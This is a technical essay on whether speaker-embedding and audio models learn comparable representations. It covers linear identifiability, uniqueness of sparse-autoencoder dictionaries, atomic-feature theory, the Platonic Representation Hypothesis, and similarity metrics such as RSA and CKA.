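If a recording has the embedding (2, 3) in model A, its log odds are 2 for b against a and 3 for c against a. Its embedding (u, v) in model B must give the same odds, so 2u = 2 and u + v = 3, and the embedding in B is (1, 2). In general, (p, q) in A becomes (p/2, q − p/2) in B.

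The theorem relates two learned spaces to each other. It does not show whether either one matches the real factors behind the data, a distinction that *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out.

Roeder and colleagues also tested how closely real networks match the theorem's prediction. For small image models, linear similarity rose with longer training, more data and larger networks. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last hidden layer, the one the theorem covers, was much more similar across the models than three earlier layers were.

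### Do speaker models meet the conditions?

For a 192-number embedding, the theorem requires at least 193 training speakers. ECAPA-TDNN was trained on 5,994 and TitaNet on 16,681. The embedding's position matters more, because the theorem requires it to come directly before the classifier. TitaNet's does, but the original x-vector network has another hidden layer between the x-vector and the classifier, so the theorem covers that layer and not the x-vector.

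The theorem can apply to models trained on different sets of speakers if the sets have enough speakers in common. The proof uses only ratios of speaker probabilities, so it is enough for the two models to agree on 193 speakers who appear in both training sets. If one set contains twice as many recordings of speaker a, speaker a's log odds shift by log 2 on every recording. That adds an offset to the map but leaves it otherwise linear.

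The theory also covers normalised embeddings. A classifier that scores each speaker by s times the cosine between the embedding and that speaker's weight vector is a softmax classifier with embeddings of length s and weights of length 1. If two such models with the same s gave the same probabilities, the linear map between their embeddings would have to preserve the length of every embedding. With enough varied recordings, the map would have to be a rotation or reflection.

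The margin is a more serious departure from the theory's assumptions. An angular margin loss artificially lowers the correct speaker's score during training, so the network learns to be more confident than the data justify. Two margin-trained models could still give the same probabilities once the margin is removed, but training does not push both towards the true probabilities, which would make them agree.

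Two near-certain classifiers can also perform equally well while their embeddings are far from linearly related. Suppose both identify the right speaker almost perfectly, but one gives two of the wrong speakers probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, and the other gives them 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶. Their losses are identical, but the log ratio between those two probabilities is 6.9 in one model and −6.9 in the other, and the embeddings depend on these ratios. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) replaces exact identifiability with a version that allows a small error, and reports that ready-made pretrained models come close to it.

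Linear identifiability is therefore a reason to try a linear map between TitaNet and ECAPA-TDNN, but it does not guarantee a good fit. Gao and colleagues trained a nonlinear network to translate between speaker models, so their results do not show whether a linear map would work. The two speaker models in *Domain-Invariant Speaker Vector Projection by Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2020) would make a better test. Both produce 512 numbers and learned to distinguish the same 7,185 VoxCeleb speakers, but they differ in architecture and only one was trained with a margin. Retraining that model without the margin would bring the pair close to the case the theorem covers.

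The theorem does not cover HuBERT and Whisper. HuBERT predicts acoustic groups and Whisper predicts text, so they have no common set of outputs over which their probabilities could match. Whisper's encoder vectors also pass through a decoder before they reach a softmax. HuBERT's final vectors have 768 numbers, so the theorem needs at least 769 groups, but HuBERT predicts only 500. The low number of matches that Aparin and colleagues found between the two models therefore does not contradict the theory.

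### When does a space have only one sparse decomposition?

Even with a perfect linear map, two SAEs could learn different directions in the same space, depending on the shape of the data. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and the dictionary has two perpendicular directions, only one of which can be active at a time. For simplicity, activations can be positive or negative. In the sparse dataset, every recording contains exactly one of two features, so its embedding is (±1, 0) or (0, ±1). In the round dataset, the embeddings are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. The table shows the average loss when the dictionary is rotated away from the coordinate axes.

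| Angle of the dictionary | Loss, sparse data | Loss, round data |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0.18 |
| 15° | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 30° | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 0.18 |

An SAE that trains well will find the same pair of directions from any seed when the data is sparse, because one pair is clearly best. If the data is round, every pair is equally good, so the result depends on where training started.

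Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved a general version of the sparse case. They assume that every data vector is an exact sum of at most k directions from a dictionary of m. They also assume that no two different combinations of k or fewer directions give the same vector, which means that any 2k directions are linearly independent. With enough varied data, any other dictionary of m directions that reproduces every vector exactly, using at most k at a time, then matches the original except for the order and scaling of its directions.

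The proof is short for k = 1. Suppose each of m features occurs alone in some recording. A competing dictionary must reproduce each of these recordings with a single direction. If it used the same direction for two of them, the two original features would lie along the same line, which the assumption rules out. So each feature has its own direction, and since the competing dictionary has only m directions, the two dictionaries match one to one.

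Larger k requires much more data. One sufficient amount is k + 1 random examples of every possible combination of k features:

N = (k + 1) × m! / [k! (m − k)!]

For 200 features with two active at a time, the formula gives 59,700 examples. For the 200-latent TitaNet dictionary, with 20 active at a time, it gives about 3 × 10²⁸, while Pluth and colleagues had 1.1 million embeddings. These amounts are always enough, and fewer examples may do. But the theorem also requires exact reconstruction, which SAEs do not achieve on real embeddings, and it does not show that training will find the best dictionary. The differences between seeds show that training often fails to find it.

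The conditions plausibly hold for Spanish. Most recordings contain no Spanish, and those that do feature many different voices, so the Spanish direction should stand out as the axes do in the sparse dataset. Every voice has some degree of pitch and brightness, so these features may be closer to the round dataset. This is the theoretical basis for the objection that voices vary continuously.

Dense data can still have preferred directions if their distribution is not round. For example, two independent qualities that are each spread evenly over a range form a square whose sides line up with the two qualities. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the data vary independently. According to *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, ICA can remove the remaining rotation between two models' spaces, so that only the order and signs of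 the coordinates differ. ICA might work well for pitch, because men's and women's voices form two clusters along it. It may therefore be worth trying alongside SAEs for graded qualities.

### The theory of atomic features

In October 2026, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* extended these uniqueness results to SAEs that are too small to hold every feature. It assumes that a model's vectors have the form

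f(x) = Az(x)

where the columns of A are the directions of M atomic features, z(x) contains their non-negative strengths, and at most K of them are active on any input. The directions must also be distinct enough for z(x) to be recoverable from f(x).

If the inputs include varied enough mixtures of every combination of K features, this dictionary is essentially unique. No other dictionary can describe every input exactly with fewer than K active features. A dictionary with fewer than M directions would need at least 2K active features on some input. The proofs were checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

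A second theorem, the recovery principle, concerns a dictionary with only m latents, fewer than the number of atomic features. It must have a nearly optimal loss and allow K active latents. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and T(m) the sum of these shares for all features rarer than the m most common. The dictionary approximately recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

for some constant C that does not depend on m. For example, if C were 2 and the shares of all features beyond the 200 most common added up to 1%, a 200-latent dictionary would recover every feature present in at least 2% of recordings. Common features should therefore appear in dictionaries of every size above some minimum, and in dictionaries trained on different data if they are common in both.

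The study tested this on two text embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using 90 million texts and SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 73% of the directions in the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger dictionaries, compared with 69% for Nemotron. More common features were more likely to persist in the larger dictionaries.

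The theory also predicts that a broad latent will split as the dictionary grows, then return when the dictionary grows further. A small dictionary has room for one latent per family of features. In a medium one, each latent combines the parent feature with one of its children, and a large one has room for separate latents for the parent and each child. The table follows the Gemini latent that best detects an initial "a", and shows how often it fires when the next letter is "b", "p" or "s".

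| Latents in dictionary | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

If speaker embeddings behave the same way, TitaNet's single Spanish latent should reappear in a large enough dictionary, alongside latents for the features that distinguish men's and women's recordings. The dip at intermediate dictionary sizes disappeared when the smaller dictionaries were allowed as many active latents as the largest, so raising k, the number of active latents, may be an easier fix than enlarging the dictionary.

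These results count against the view that every change in dictionary size produces a new set of features. They do not establish that atomic features exist, since a quarter or more of the small dictionary's directions did not persist. They also come mainly from comparisons within one model. Predicting that two models share features requires the further assumption that both have the same z(x) and differ only in their directions. The study matched the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries and found about 11,000 pairs of latents (8% of each dictionary) with a correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 pairs (21%) at a threshold of 0.5. The matches include specific topics such as trade tariffs and mechanical bearings. Without a comparison between dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds, it is unclear how many of the unmatched latents reflect a difference between the models.

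### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose more broadly that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. They give three reasons. A model that has to solve more tasks has fewer suitable representations to choose from. A larger model is more likely to find the best representation. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, and this tendency strengthens as they grow.

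They also work out an idealised case. Suppose a model learns to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time. Under certain assumptions, its best embedding satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together and c is a constant. If images and text were both lossless, one-to-one records of the same events, these probabilities would be the same for both. An image model and a text model would then have the same dot products, apart from the constant. Even complete convergence of this kind would leave the two models free to differ by a rotation.

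As evidence, Huh and colleagues ran 1,024 Wikipedia images through vision models and their captions through language models. For each image–caption pair, they measured the fraction of its ten nearest neighbours that were the same in both models. This overlap was larger for better language models but reached only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that a collection of only 1,024 pictures can reveal only coarse agreement, because the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. Among millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between the nearest neighbours in one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, but it stayed stable when they increased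 the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection. The upward trend also did not continue in recent language models when their ability was judged by reasoning benchmarks.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, because ten neighbours cover a smaller region as the collection grows. That is true, but pairs of models for the same kind of data kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in equally large collections, so the fall reflects a real difference in fine detail between images and text.

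Two audio models that process the same recordings are more like those same-data pairs, so the criticism by Koepke and colleagues gives little reason to expect them to diverge. The group's only audio test compared the audio encoder Dasheng with language models reading captions. The overlap shrank in the same way as the number of clips grew to 100,000, and stronger language models did not match the audio encoder any better. The short captions may have limited the agreement.

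The hypothesis gives less reason to expect shared features in speaker models. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that do well on many tasks, and say that special-purpose ones might not converge. TitaNet and ECAPA-TDNN each do a single task. Linear identifiability is more relevant to them because it assumes that the two models do the same task, not that each does many.

### How similar are whole audio spaces?

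Most published similarity scores for audio are for general speech models. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) used RSA, the rank correlation between two sets of distances, to compare 27 representations with the acoustic layout of vowels in 15 languages. The vowels' first two formants served as a fixed reference in place of a second model.

| Representation | Median correlation |
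|---|---|
| Trained speech and audio models | 0.90 |
| Spectral features, no learning | 0.85 |
| Neural audio codecs | 0.84 |
| Untrained networks | 0.50 |
| Vision model | 0.33 |

If two models each have a correlation of 0.90 with the same reference, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.90² − (1 − 0.90²) = 0.62. Trained speech models therefore share much of their vowel layout. But plain spectral features do almost as well, so most of this similarity could come from the sound itself. The choice of vowels also matters. Comparing a different set of the same size changed the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average, more than twice the effect being measured.

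Untrained networks can look more alike than trained ones. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measures similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the dot products between inputs' representations in one model with those in the other. It reports a score of 0.864 for randomly initialised language models and 0.612 for trained ones.

El Kheir, Ali and Chowdhury (2024), in *Speech Representation Analysis based on Inter- and Intra-Model Similarities*, compared HuBERT with wav2vec 2.0 on more than 700,000 frames of speech. They matched each neuron with the neuron in the other model that correlated best with it, then used linear regression to predict each neuron from a whole layer of the other model. Individual neurons were very different between the models, but the regressions fitted well except in the final layers, which remained distinct. They present these scores as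 heatmaps, so exact values are not available. They attribute the differences to the training objective, whereas *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (2025) points to HuBERT's repeated rounds of clustering and retraining.

*Evaluating Speaker Identity Coding in Self-supervised Models and Humans* (2024) found that the final layers of the speech models HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec had very low CKA with almost all other representations. Their early layers were the most similar to spectrograms. Low CKA doesn't rule out a good linear map, because CKA, like RSA, is sensitive to stretching.

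### Why similar geometry does not give matching latents

*Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (2020) notes that two models can score high on measures that compare their whole spaces even if no two individual elements behave alike. Suppose one model's vectors are a random rotation of another's, with 768 uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance. RSA, CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap are then all perfect, and a regression predicts every coordinate exactly. But a typical coordinate's best match in the other model has a correlation of only about 0.11.

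An SAE can undo the rotation only if the data have one best dictionary. HuBERT and Whisper could in principle have similar spaces but few matching latents, although the available scores do not show how similar their spaces are.

Latents can also match when the geometry differs. Suppose models A and B both represent Spanish and hold music along separate directions, but B makes the hold-music direction ten times as long. This changes distances and nearest neighbours and lowers RSA and CKA. The ideal latents still fire on the same recordings, with activations that differ only by a constant factor. In practice, training an SAE on B would favour reconstructing hold music, because errors there add more to the loss, and the SAE might miss a weaker feature that A's SAE captures. Rescaling both spaces so that every direction has equal variance before training the SAEs would reduce this difference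 but could amplify noise.
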